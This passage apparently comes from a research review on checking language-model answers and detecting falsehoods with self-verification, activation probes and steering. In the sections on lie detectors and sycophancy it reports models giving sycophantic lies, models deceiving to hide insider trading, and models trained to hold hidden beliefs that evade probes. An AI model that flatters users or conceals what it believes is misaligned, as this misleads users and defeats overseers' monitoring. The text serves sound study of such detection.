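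Suppose a model is right half the time and accepts 80% of its right answers when it checks them. If it also accepts 12% of its wrong answers, 87% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 37 percentage points. If it accepts 70% of its wrong answers, 53% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 3 points.

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine tasks. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model from another family check them. The gains were larger in mathematics and logic than in tasks that depend on knowledge. Lu and colleagues argue that in knowledge tasks, checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as finding it.

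They also found that reasoning training made models more likely to accept their own errors. The gains may be small partly because these models have already checked their work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Recognition is also weak when facts change. When Davidson and colleagues trained their models on a new answer to replace an old one, the models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted both answers as true. A model could similarly state a current medical guideline and also confirm the outdated one.

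### Checking questions and self-critique

Chain-of-verification, which Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced in 2023, breaks the check into smaller questions. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists its four steps:

1. The model drafts a response, such as a list of three novels by one author.
2. It writes questions that test the facts in the draft, such as who wrote each novel.
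3. It answers each question separately.
4. It revises the draft to fit those answers.

Answering separately keeps the model from simply agreeing with its draft. But the answers still come from the same model, so it can confirm its own errors, especially in specialized fields. Outside evidence can correct such errors. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), checking and correcting claims against the guidelines cut the number of hallucinations from 284 to 32.

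A looser procedure asks the model to criticize its answer and then revise it. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that models often failed to improve their reasoning this way without outside feedback. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues repeated the test with five newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The percentages below combine the five models. In the logic task, a model must choose true or false for each variable so that a formula holds.

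| Task | Right at first | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic formulas | 69% | 1% | 59% |
| Hard reasoning, open answers | 40% | 12% | 18% |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 46% | 17% | 18% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 17% | 48% | 15% |

On the logic formulas, a model can test its answer by substituting it into the formula, and it almost never changes a right answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, which requires expert knowledge as well as reasoning, revision made nearly half of the right answers wrong. Accuracy still rose by 4 percentage points, because about five times as many answers were wrong as right before revision. At these rates, revision raises accuracy only when fewer than about 23% of a model's initial answers are right.

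The rates vary by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate on the exam, lost 27% of its right answers and corrected 16% of its wrong ones, for a net gain of about one point. Among the reasoning tasks, Stav and colleagues found larger gains on those that other models rated as easier to verify. They did not compare revision with generating more answers, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

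### How a score fluctuates in a follow-up conversation

A model's tendency to waver can itself be a sign of error. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, continue the conversation after an answer with a series of follow-up prompts, until the model has given 20 responses. A probe gives each response k a score S_k for how likely it is to be false. SpikeScore is the sharpest bend in this series:

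$$\mathrm{SpikeScore} = \max_k \,\lvert S_{k+1} - 2S_k + S_{k-1}\rvert$$

If three successive scores are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, the bend is 1.3, while scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 give 0.1. The method treats an answer as a hallucination if its SpikeScore is above a chosen threshold.

Deng and colleagues used six question sets covering trivia, common sense, two kinds of reading comprehension and two kinds of mathematics. They trained a separate version of the probe on each set and tested it on the other five. The table shows the average AUROC across all six versions and four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

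| Method | Labeled data from another domain? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | No | 0.52 |
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.65 |
| InterrogateLLM | No | 0.68 |
| The same probe on the first answer only | Yes | 0.57 |
| ICR Probe, designed to transfer | Yes | 0.74 |
| SpikeScore without a trained probe | No | 0.70 to 0.73 |
| SpikeScore | Yes | 0.77 |

The follow-up conversation raised the probe's AUROC in new domains from 0.57 to 0.77. SpikeScore still reached 0.70 to 0.73 when Deng and colleagues replaced the probe with scores that need no training, so most of its performance does not depend on labeled data. SpikeScore's lead over ICR Probe was about 0.04 with the two stronger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, and at most 0.01 with the other two.

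Deng and colleagues also derive a lower bound of 0.775 on SpikeScore's AUROC. The bound assumes averages and spreads that they observed on their own test sets, so it isn't guaranteed to hold for a domain they didn't test. With Llama-3.1-8B, three of the six versions had average AUROCs below 0.775, though the bound applies to a pooled mixture of the test sets rather than to these averages.

The results for an untrained version with Llama-3.2-3B are hard to explain. Its AUROC was 0.81 when the tests left out CoQA, a set of conversational reading questions, and 0.63 to 0.70 when they left out any other set. If these are averages over the remaining sets, its AUROC on CoQA would have to be about 0.03, far worse than guessing. The comparison between training domains is therefore less reliable than the overall ranking of methods.

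### Training a model to verify

Developers can also build the check into a model by fine-tuning. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) had each model answer a trivia question, then a related checking question, then the trivia question again. If the two answers to the trivia question conflicted, the example ended in an abstention. They then trained the model on these examples, leaving its false answers in the text but not rewarding the model for reproducing them. A larger model wrote the checking questions and judged consistency, so the training data did not come from the model alone.

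On new trivia questions, the training lowered Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers from 22% to 10% of all questions and its right answers from 77% to 74%. Resampling did almost as well, with 11% wrong and 74% right. The next table compares the methods on three question sets not used in training. The F1 score combines the accuracy of attempted answers with the share of originally right answers that the model still gives.

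| Method, Gemma-2-9B | TriviaQA (familiar) | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training to abstain on questions it got wrong | 86 | 51 | 65 | 64 |
| Resampling | 90 | 66 | 72 | 68 |
| Training to verify | 91 | 66 | 74 | 70 |

Training to verify transferred much better than training to abstain, but it improved on plain resampling by at most 2 points. All four sets contain factual questions, so the transfer was between similar tasks.

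The verification examples did not transfer well between models. After training on Gemma-2-9B's examples, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on only 0.3% of questions and Gemma-2-2B on only 4%. Altinisik and colleagues attribute such failures to differences between model families, but the two Gemma models belong to the same family. Training on a stronger model's examples may lead a weaker model to attempt questions it can't answer correctly.

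Training on mathematics can also improve self-verification, but it has mostly been tested on mathematics. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model only to check its own solutions made it about as good at solving problems as training it to solve them. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026), training on grade-school problems with verified reasoning raised accuracy on a harder set from 45.5% to 51.2%. The gains were smaller in geometry and combinatorics, where arithmetic checks are less useful. *FABSVer* (2026) also trains self-verification for mathematical reasoning.

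These experiments don't show whether the skill transfers to factual recall, where there is no calculation to repeat. Wu and colleagues' math-trained model became better at ranking its answers to factual questions by confidence, so some ability to judge uncertainty can transfer. But rechecking a calculation is a different skill, and Lu and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning training can leave a model no better at rejecting its own false answers.

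### What the extra calls buy

| Check | Extra model calls per answer | Measured benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Asking whether the answer is true | 1, very short | AUROC of 0.84 on varying trivia errors, 0.72 on consistent ones |
| Critique and revision | 1 or 2 | Accuracy up 18 points on logic formulas, 2 to 6 points on the other tasks |
| Semantic entropy | 10, plus comparisons between answers | AUROC of 0.91 on varying trivia errors, 0.46 on consistent ones |
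| SpikeScore | 19, in a growing conversation | AUROC of 0.77 in new domains, against 0.65 for semantic entropy |
| Training to verify | None, but longer responses | Wrong trivia answers down from 22% to 10% of all questions |

Chain-of-verification with five checking questions takes seven extra calls: one to write the questions, five to answer them and one to revise.

More calls to the model do not always make a check more accurate. AUROC over a mixture of errors is the weighted average of the AUROCs for each kind, provided each kind is compared with the same set of right answers. By Tan and colleagues' figures, asking the model once would beat semantic entropy with ten samples if consistent errors made up more than about 23% of errors in trivia, or 43% in science. At the 12% that the pilot study found on SQuAD, semantic entropy would still do better. Consistent errors make up a larger share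 of larger models' errors, so asking once may suit those models better.

### Checking without domain data

A self-check needs no domain data in the sense that nobody has to supply labeled answers or documents from the domain to compute the score, but it still depends on what the model learned about that domain in training. Repeating an arithmetic calculation produces new evidence because a slip in one attempt may not recur in the next. For a memorized fact, sampling another answer or rewording the question can expose a weak or uncertain memory, but an error the model learned firmly will usually pass the check.

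The procedure can therefore be the same in every domain while its reliability differs. A legal team could run semantic entropy without any legal training data, but a low score would be little evidence of accuracy if the model had learned an overturned precedent as current law. The team would have to check a sample of the consistent answers against legal sources to find out how often that happens, and it would need labeled answers to choose a sensible threshold.

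## Probes trained in one domain and tested in another

A self-check depends on what the model writes, so it tends to miss errors that the model repeats every time. A probe, which reads the model's activations, might catch them. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found cases in which a model's activations indicated the right answer even though the model consistently gave a wrong one. But a probe needs labeled examples, and a company that wants to monitor legal answers may have labels only for trivia. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether a probe trained on one subject or task works on another.

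### How a linear probe works

The researcher runs labeled texts through the model and records the activations at one layer and one position, usually the last token. Each text becomes a vector h of several thousand numbers, with a label y of +1 if it is true and −1 if it is false. A linear probe gives the text the score θ·h + b, where θ is a direction in activation space and b is a constant. Logistic regression chooses θ and b to minimize

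$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\left(1+e^{-y_i(\theta\cdot h_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

A true text with a score of 2 adds 0.13 to the sum, and a false text with the same score adds 2.13. The last term keeps the weights small so that the probe fits fewer chance patterns in the training set. A simpler method sets θ to the average activation of the true texts minus the average activation of the false ones. To test transfer, researchers keep θ fixed and score texts from another domain.

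Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested whether probes can create a truth direction that the model doesn't have. On held-out statements about animals, their probes had an AUROC of 1.0 with Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.50 to 0.58 with the same network given random weights. The signal therefore comes from the model's training, though this doesn't prove that it represents truth.

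A probe's performance also depends on which token it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the most informative token is the answer, "Hartford". When Orgad and colleagues probed Mistral-7B-Instruct at the answer token instead of the last token, AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics.

### Why negation broke the early probes

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements about several subjects and found that the probes also worked on a subject left out of the training. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested similar probes on negated statements, such as "Paris is not in Australia", and accuracy dropped by roughly 20%, apparently because the probes had learned something other than truth.

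Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 that activations contain two relevant directions. Along the first, g, true statements fall on the same side whether or not they are negated. Along the second, s, negation swaps the sides. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The relevant part of the activation is then tg + tps. A probe trained on affirmative statements learns the direction g + s. If g and s are perpendicular, its score for a negated statement is

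$$t\,(g-s)\cdot(g+s)=t\left(\lVert g\rVert^2-\lVert s\rVert^2\right)$$

The probe ranks negated statements correctly if g is the longer vector and backward if s is.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured both directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, s explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and g about 10%. Probes trained on affirmative statements at layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, with an AUROC near 0. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, the two directions explained about 33% each. In the middle layers, g explained more than s, and the probes worked on negated statements.

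Bao and colleagues attribute the failures to weak models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The AUROC was above 0.5 on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, an AUROC just above 0.5 is barely better than chance. They also probed Llama-3.1-8B at about layer 12, where the two directions roughly cancel and a probe could succeed on one topic and fail on another. Some of the difference between models could therefore come from the choice of layer.

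### Training on many datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested larger changes of task in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They first trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The probe was right on 82% of new examples from the same set. On eight other datasets, where half the examples were false, it was right only 54% of the time. Asking the model whether each answer was correct did better on those datasets, at 63%.

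They then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested on the same eight datasets, which cover three other kinds of task. Accuracy rose to about 70%, compared with 79% for a probe whose training also included the test datasets. The probe therefore kept about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing when tested on kinds of task it had not seen. The variety of datasets mattered much more than the number of examples in each, since 10 examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

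The gap between 70% and 79% is larger for news summaries than for short factual questions. Averaged over three sets of short factual questions, the logistic probe scored 71% when it wasn't trained on them and 75% when it was. For two sets of news summaries, the scores were 72% and 93%. GPT-4 wrote the false answers for most of the text-generation datasets, while the true ones came from the original data. A probe trained on the summaries may therefore have learned partly to recognize GPT-4's style. If so, the gap overstates how much truth-related signal failed to transfer.

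### Training on a model's own answers

Liu and colleagues labeled answers that they supplied to the model. Orgad and colleagues had four models write their own answers to tasks from ten datasets, then trained probes to detect the wrong ones. The probes transferred between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. On tasks that need different skills, such as judging the sentiment of a review, the probes did no better than scores based on the model's output probabilities. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several notions of truth.

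Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found much the same with seven datasets. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), but not to or from biology and mathematics. When they plotted the activations, most tasks formed separate clusters, and the difference between right and wrong answers was small compared with the difference between tasks.

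They also left each task out in turn and trained a probe on the other six. Performance dropped substantially on every left-out task. In another test, they let the probe use labels from the target task but required its direction to be a combination of the directions from the other six. It still did worse than an ordinary probe trained on that task, so the other six directions did not capture part of the useful signal.

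### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues argue that models have both general and domain-specific truth directions, so both sides are partly right. Their main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and about 1,200 statements for each of four kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical and fictional. A fifth set had 4,000 judgments about whether an action is wrong. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the statements for the first four sets, and the researchers removed ambiguous ones by hand. They varied how the false statements differed from the true ones, for example by changing a number or a name in some and adding "not" in others.

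Within each domain, the probes had an AUROC above 0.95, and a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. The probes also transferred to some older tests in which a prompt gives the model a reason to deceive, such as to conceal insider trading. On sycophantic lies, their AUROC was about 0.55. That test used pairs of examples with the same user biography and question, which differed only in the user's preferred answer and the model's reply, so a probe couldn't score well just by recognizing a pushy user.

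The AUROC was similarly low on statements made after an instruction to play a dishonest person, but it means something different there because a true statement counts as the lie. A probe that tracked only factual truth would score near 0 on this set, and the ordinary probes did not. A probe trained on this set scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. That is worse than guessing, but reversing its scores would give about 0.72, so it had still learned something about factual truth.

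Post-training moves the direction for sycophantic lying away from the others and also weakens transfer. Ying and colleagues trained probes on the four kinds of statement and tested them on sycophantic lies, using stronger regularization than in the main tests. The AUROC was 0.74 for the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 for their chat versions. Two Qwen models showed a similar change only with the stronger regularization. Even in the base models, probes transferred much less well to sycophantic lies than between kinds of factual statement, so post-training explains only part of the failure.

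Later tests found similar weaknesses with other kinds of lie. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that lie detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie. But the probes did much worse on 13 models that Cooney had trained to hold hidden beliefs. A detector based on the models' written reasoning still reached 82% balanced accuracy, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs.

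### When two directions are really similar

Cosine similarity is the usual way to compare the directions of two probes. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are orthogonal (perpendicular) and −1 if they are opposite. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compares directions trained on school science, biology and common misconceptions in five models. Most of the cosines are between −0.17 and 0.17, and none is above 0.31. Azizian and colleagues report values mostly below 0.5 and describe the directions as nearly orthogonal. That is a loose use of "orthogonal", because two random directions in their 3,584-dimensional space would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

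The plain cosine has a more basic problem. It gives every dimension equal weight, including those in which the activations barely vary and which therefore hardly affect the probe's scores. Ying and colleagues weight the dimensions by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Suppose one probe has the direction (1, 5) and another has (1, −5), and the two features are uncorrelated, with variances of 100 and 1. The plain cosine is (1 − 25)/26, or −0.92, so the probes look almost opposite. The weighted cosine is (100 − 25)/(100 + 25), or 0.6. The probes give the second feature weights of opposite sign, but that feature varies so little that their scores still tend to rise and fall together.

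Across pairs of domains in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC after transfer (R² = 0.98), while the plain cosine explained 56%. The plain cosine was near zero for most pairs, including definitions and empirical facts, even though probes transferred almost perfectly between those two. The activations have fewer than 200 effective dimensions out of 8,192, so most of the plain cosine comes from dimensions along which the activations barely vary.

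The close fit is partly expected, because the weighted cosine is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If a probe trained on the test domain is nearly always right, any other probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores must also rank the examples well. Computing the weighted cosine also requires labels from the test domain to train a probe there, so a developer cannot use it to predict whether a probe will work in an unlabeled domain. The close fit does show that a low plain cosine is poor evidence for separate truth directions, but it does not cast doubt on the transfer failures that Azizian and colleagues measured directly.

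### Erasing directions

A probe finds only one direction, even if others would work as well. To look for more, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their domains, removed its direction from the activations and trained another. If v is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, the removal replaces each activation h with

$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v$$

Several perpendicular directions worked across all the domains. The first had accuracies ranging from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. After these directions and those shared by smaller groups of domains were removed, new probes trained on each domain alone were still accurate in that domain but mostly close to guessing elsewhere. The procedure partly explains the poor transfer, because it had already removed the shared signals. The accuracy within each domain is more informative, because it shows that each domain still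 had a usable signal of its own.

A second experiment erased everything that a linear probe could use to detect one kind of truth, then retrained the probes. The AUROC for the erased kind fell to 0.5, as intended, while probes for the other kinds remained nearly perfect in their own domains. If all five kinds relied on a single direction, erasing it for one would have made the others undetectable too. Before the erasure, all five kinds had transferred well to one another. Afterward, the retrained probes transferred well to some of the remaining domains but failed on others. If the directions were entirely separate, erasing one would have left transfer between the others unchanged.

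Ying and colleagues fitted a simple model to these results, in which the AUROC above chance from domain A to domain B is the sum of the contributions from every group of directions that both domains use. In this model, erasing a third domain removes the groups it shares with A and B. The best fit put most of the weight on directions shared by three to six domains. This estimate assumes that contributions add up, but the erasure results support partial sharing even without that assumption.

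### What joint training can show

Ying and colleagues take the success of their joint probe as evidence of a domain-general direction that the single-domain probes had missed. Azizian and colleagues' results show that a joint probe can also succeed by adding up task-specific signals. Their joint probe did nearly as well on each task as a probe trained on that task alone, and adding the seven separate probes worked about as well as joint training. Adding them works if each probe's score varies little with correctness outside its own task, because the other six then mostly don't change how that task's answers are ranked. But when they left a task out of the joint training, the probe did substantially worse on it.

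Another reason for caution is that in one domain the model was instructed to play a dishonest person. The joint probe had to score true statements high in the ordinary domains and low in that one. A direction that tracks only factual truth could not do both. The probe may have found a more abstract signal, such as whether a statement is what the context calls for, or it may have combined factual truth with a signal that is active only under that instruction.

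The decisive test for sycophancy would be to train a probe on every other domain, including the other kinds of lie, and then test it on sycophancy. Ying and colleagues don't report such a test. Their joint probe did well on the three older deception tests, which appear to have been excluded from its training data, though the paper isn't clear about this. If they were excluded, the result is evidence of real transfer, but some probes trained on a single kind of truth had also done well on those tests. Ying and colleagues write that reliably detecting sycophantic lies still requires examples of them, and that even a broadly trained probe may miss new kinds of deception.

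Liu and colleagues' result on kinds of task their probe had not been trained on is still the better evidence for a shared signal. They trained on 41 datasets, compared with six in Azizian and colleagues' test, and combined readings from many places in the network. They also supplied the false answers instead of using the model's own mistakes. Any of these differences could explain why their probe transferred better.

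### Harder questions and different prompts

Poulis and colleagues made statements harder to judge while keeping the required knowledge the same. Their simplest statements place one city in a country, and others require counting how many cities in a list are in a given country. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The model's activations on the longer lists therefore contained a signal that the first probe missed. A list of two can be checked by recalling two facts, so training on those lists may not have required the probe to use a signal for counting.

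Arithmetic shows a different kind of failure. A probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. But with one of the prompts, even a probe trained on three-operation equations reached only 0.59 on them. The model had to judge these equations without writing out any steps, and it may not have computed the answers, in which case there was little signal to transfer.

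A difference in subject did not by itself prevent transfer. A probe trained on one-operation arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple statements about cities, and nearly 1.0 when the prompt asked the model to judge whether the statement was correct. With such instructions, a probe trained on two-operation arithmetic also reached 0.96 on the city statements. But when Poulis and colleagues added the question "Is the following correct?", probes trained without it did much worse at some layers. A developer who edits a system's prompt may therefore need to retrain the probe, even if the subject stays the same.

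Differences in difficulty may matter less when a model writes out its reasoning. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small two-layer network to predict, at every point in a written solution, whether the final answer would be right. They used two sets of math problems of very different difficulty. Phi-3-mini solved 87% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K and 16% of the competition problems in OlympiadBench, while a Qwen model solved 88% and 43%.

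The network transferred between grade-school and competition problems without retraining. When trained on grade-school problems, it chose which competition answers to withhold almost as well as when trained on competition problems. The gap was slightly larger in the reverse direction. In both directions, it beat every method in the comparison that decides only once, before or during the solution.

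Here the model had written down its intermediate steps, so the activations could reflect them, which may explain the apparent inconsistency with the results on arithmetic equations. Both sets are mathematics with worked solutions and differ only in difficulty, so part of the signal that transfers could be specific to such solutions. For example, wrong solutions tend to be longer than right ones.

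### From statements to answers

Bao and colleagues changed the format as well as the subject between training and testing. They trained probes on simple factual statements and applied them to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and to Llama-3.1-8B's own answers to trivia questions. The probes did better than guessing on both, and usually did better still when the prompt included worked examples. On MMLU, whether those examples were correct made little difference.

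On the trivia questions, 55% of the model's sampled answers were right. A probe that had not been trained on trivia questions accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were right, so only about 20% of the rejected answers were right. The probe filtered out many errors, but more than a third of the answers it accepted were still wrong.

Probes trained on part of the MMLU exam generally had lower AUROCs on the rest of the exam than probes trained on the simple statements. The statements are short and clearly true or false, whereas an exam question may be ambiguous or beyond the model's knowledge. Clean training examples from another domain can therefore be more useful than noisy ones from the domain being tested.

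### Detectors built from neurons

Vaddi and Vaddi used individual neurons instead of a whole activation vector. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the length of the vector through which it affects the rest of the network, which gave about 322,000 to 917,000 scores per question. They then trained a sparse logistic regression, which sets most weights to zero, to predict from these scores whether the model's answer was wrong. The table gives the average AUROC for five models.

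| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Legal | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Financial | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Science | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Moral | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Code | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

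The transfer gap averaged 0.220 and ranged from 0.160 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.294 for Phi-3.5-mini. It did not grow or shrink steadily with model size.

Probes transferred best between law and science, reaching 0.87 in one direction and 0.85 in the other for Mistral-7B. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both subjects require structured reasoning. A simpler explanation is that both datasets are multiple-choice, while the others ask for a short answer or a category. In most of the table's comparisons, the task changes along with the subject.

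Some individual results were far below 0.5. For Nemotron-4B, a detector trained on code scored 0.21 on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret this as evidence that the same neurons signal errors in one domain and correct answers in the other. The yes/no answer format could also produce this effect. If a model says "yes" too often in one dataset and "no" too often in another, neurons that track the word "yes" will predict errors in the first and correct answers in the second. Some test sets were also small, with as few as 26 examples for one model's moral questions.

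Sparse detectors exaggerate how different two domains are, because they tend to keep one of several neurons that carry similar information and drop the rest. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained their detectors on the same data with different random seeds, two versions shared, on average, only 47% of the neurons that either selected. Azizian and colleagues used a similar method and found less than 15% overlap between most pairs of tasks. That is clearly lower, but it should be compared with the overlap between repeated runs on one task rather than with 100%.

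### Detectors that recognize the task

A detector can also do well in its own domain without detecting errors. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined RAGTruth, a dataset of model responses based on supplied documents that includes question answering, summarization and writing text from structured data. For Llama-2-7B, 86% of the responses written from structured data contained a hallucination, compared with 52% of the answers to questions and 46% of the summaries.

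A rule that labels every response to structured data a hallucination and every other response correct, regardless of what the response says, had an AUROC of 0.71. ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses the model's attention and internal activations, scored 0.73 to 0.75 on the same data. Within each of the three tasks, one version of ReDeEP scored only 0.64, 0.58 and 0.40. The structured data comes in a distinctive computer format, which a linear probe could recognize from the activations with an AUROC of 1.0.

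Within each task, simple linear probes scored 0.64 to 0.69, better than ReDeEP. But when Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, every method scored between 0.48 and 0.55. These results are weaker evidence against a shared truth signal than they seem, because the detectors had found little signal beyond the type of task.

The same problem can make a joint probe look better than it is. If one domain has many more errors than another, a probe can raise its overall AUROC by detecting the domain. Researchers can prevent this by computing AUROC separately for each domain and balancing the labels. Von Klinski and colleagues provide a similar safeguard by comparing true and false answers from the same character, so a probe can't succeed by detecting the character.

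### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Labeled text in training | What the detector reads | What changes in the test | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, kinds of truth | Supplied statements | One middle layer, averaged over the response | Kind of truth | Good |
| Ying and colleagues, sycophancy | Supplied statements | The same | Motive, and who wrote the answer | Near guessing |
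| Bao and colleagues | Supplied statements | One layer, last token | Subject, format, and who wrote some of the answers | Better than guessing |
| Liu and colleagues | Supplied answers | Selected attention outputs | Kind of task | Moderate |
| Azizian and colleagues | The model's own answers | Last layer, end of the answer | Subject and task | Good among factual sets, otherwise poor |
| Davidov and colleagues | The model's own solutions | Last layer, every token | Difficulty | Nearly as good as within a domain |
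| Vaddi and Vaddi | The model's own answers | A sparse set of neurons | Subject and task | Mostly poor |

The labels can refer to two different abilities, detecting false statements supplied to the model and detecting the model's own errors. Ying and colleagues asked for basic, widely known facts, so the model had usually learned whether a supplied statement was true. A probe can then detect a conflict between the statement and what the model has learned. An honest mistake may involve no such conflict, because the model has given the answer it rates most plausible. A probe for the model's own errors must rely on signs of uncertainty or faulty reasoning, which may differ more between recalling a name and solving an equation than signs of conflict do. This explanation doesn't fit sycophantic lies, because the model had given a different answer when nobody pressed it.

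The choice of which activations a probe reads explains some failures but not all. A poor choice of layer can reverse a probe's ranking of negated statements, and comparisons based on sparse neurons are unstable. But Orgad and colleagues used the layer and token that worked best and still found poor transfer between skills. Azizian and colleagues also tried an earlier layer and a different token, with similar results.

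How much the test differs from the training data seems to matter most. Probes usually still work on a new subject when the task stays the same, as they did from definitions to empirical facts and between sets of trivia questions. They do worse when the model must use a different skill, and worst when it has a new motive to mislead. Biology is a possible exception, since Azizian and colleagues' probes transferred poorly between biology and general factual questions. However, the biology questions may also differ in format and difficulty, and no study has varied subject, format and difficulty one at a time while also comparing answers supplied to the model with its own answers.

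## Experiments that change truthfulness in one place and look for effects elsewhere

A probe can show that a model's activations contain information about truth, but not that the model uses this information to choose its answers. For example, a probe might detect errors by recognizing that a question concerns an obscure person. Removing that signal wouldn't teach the model anything about the person, and its answer might stay the same. Researchers therefore change the signal and observe the effect on the answers. In steering, they replace the activations h at one layer with

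$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

where d is a direction and α sets the strength of the push, and let the rest of the network run normally. A good experiment also includes an equally strong push in a random direction, because any large disturbance will change some answers.

Fine-tuning is a cruder way to intervene. If one property controls truthfulness in every subject, training a model to give false answers about cooking should also make it less truthful about history.

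### Steering along truth directions

In 2023, Li, Patel and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention, which steers selected attention heads while the model generates text. This made the model's answers more truthful, so at least some truth-related activations affect its output.

Ying and colleagues later steered Llama-3.1-8B along general and domain-specific directions found with their erasure procedure. They tested both kinds on 1,024 questions from a verified version of SimpleQA. For each question, they took the right answer and a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, borrowed from a different question. They then measured how steering changed

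$$\log P(\text{right answer}) - \log P(\text{wrong answer})$$

The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, since an increase of 0.05 turns a 4-to-1 preference for the right answer into about 4.2 to 1. Steering did almost nothing when the model initially favored the wrong answer. When the model was already most confident in the right answer, the domain-specific directions added about 0.10 and the general direction subtracted about 0.11. Steering therefore adjusted the model's confidence but seldom changed which answer it favored.

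Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be a blend of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. If so, a general direction would be useful for monitoring a model but not for controlling it. The choice of test may also explain part of the result. Ying and colleagues trained the general direction on sycophantic lies as well as facts, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. SimpleQA questions don't involve a user whom the model might try to please, so a direction that partly tracks sycophancy has little to correct there.

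A general honesty direction worked much better in a test of honesty under pressure. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice lowered its honesty score on MASK from 56% to 46%. Steering the fine-tuned model along an honesty direction taken from the original model raised the score to 79% with one method and 75% with another, though evasive answers may account for some of the gain.

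The two results are compatible because they concern different abilities. Ying and colleagues measured how strongly the model favored a right answer without pressure, while MASK measures whether a model's statements match what it otherwise treats as true. Steering can't supply a fact the model lacks, which fits the finding by Simhi and colleagues that steering helped most when the model had the relevant knowledge.

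### Neurons that predict errors

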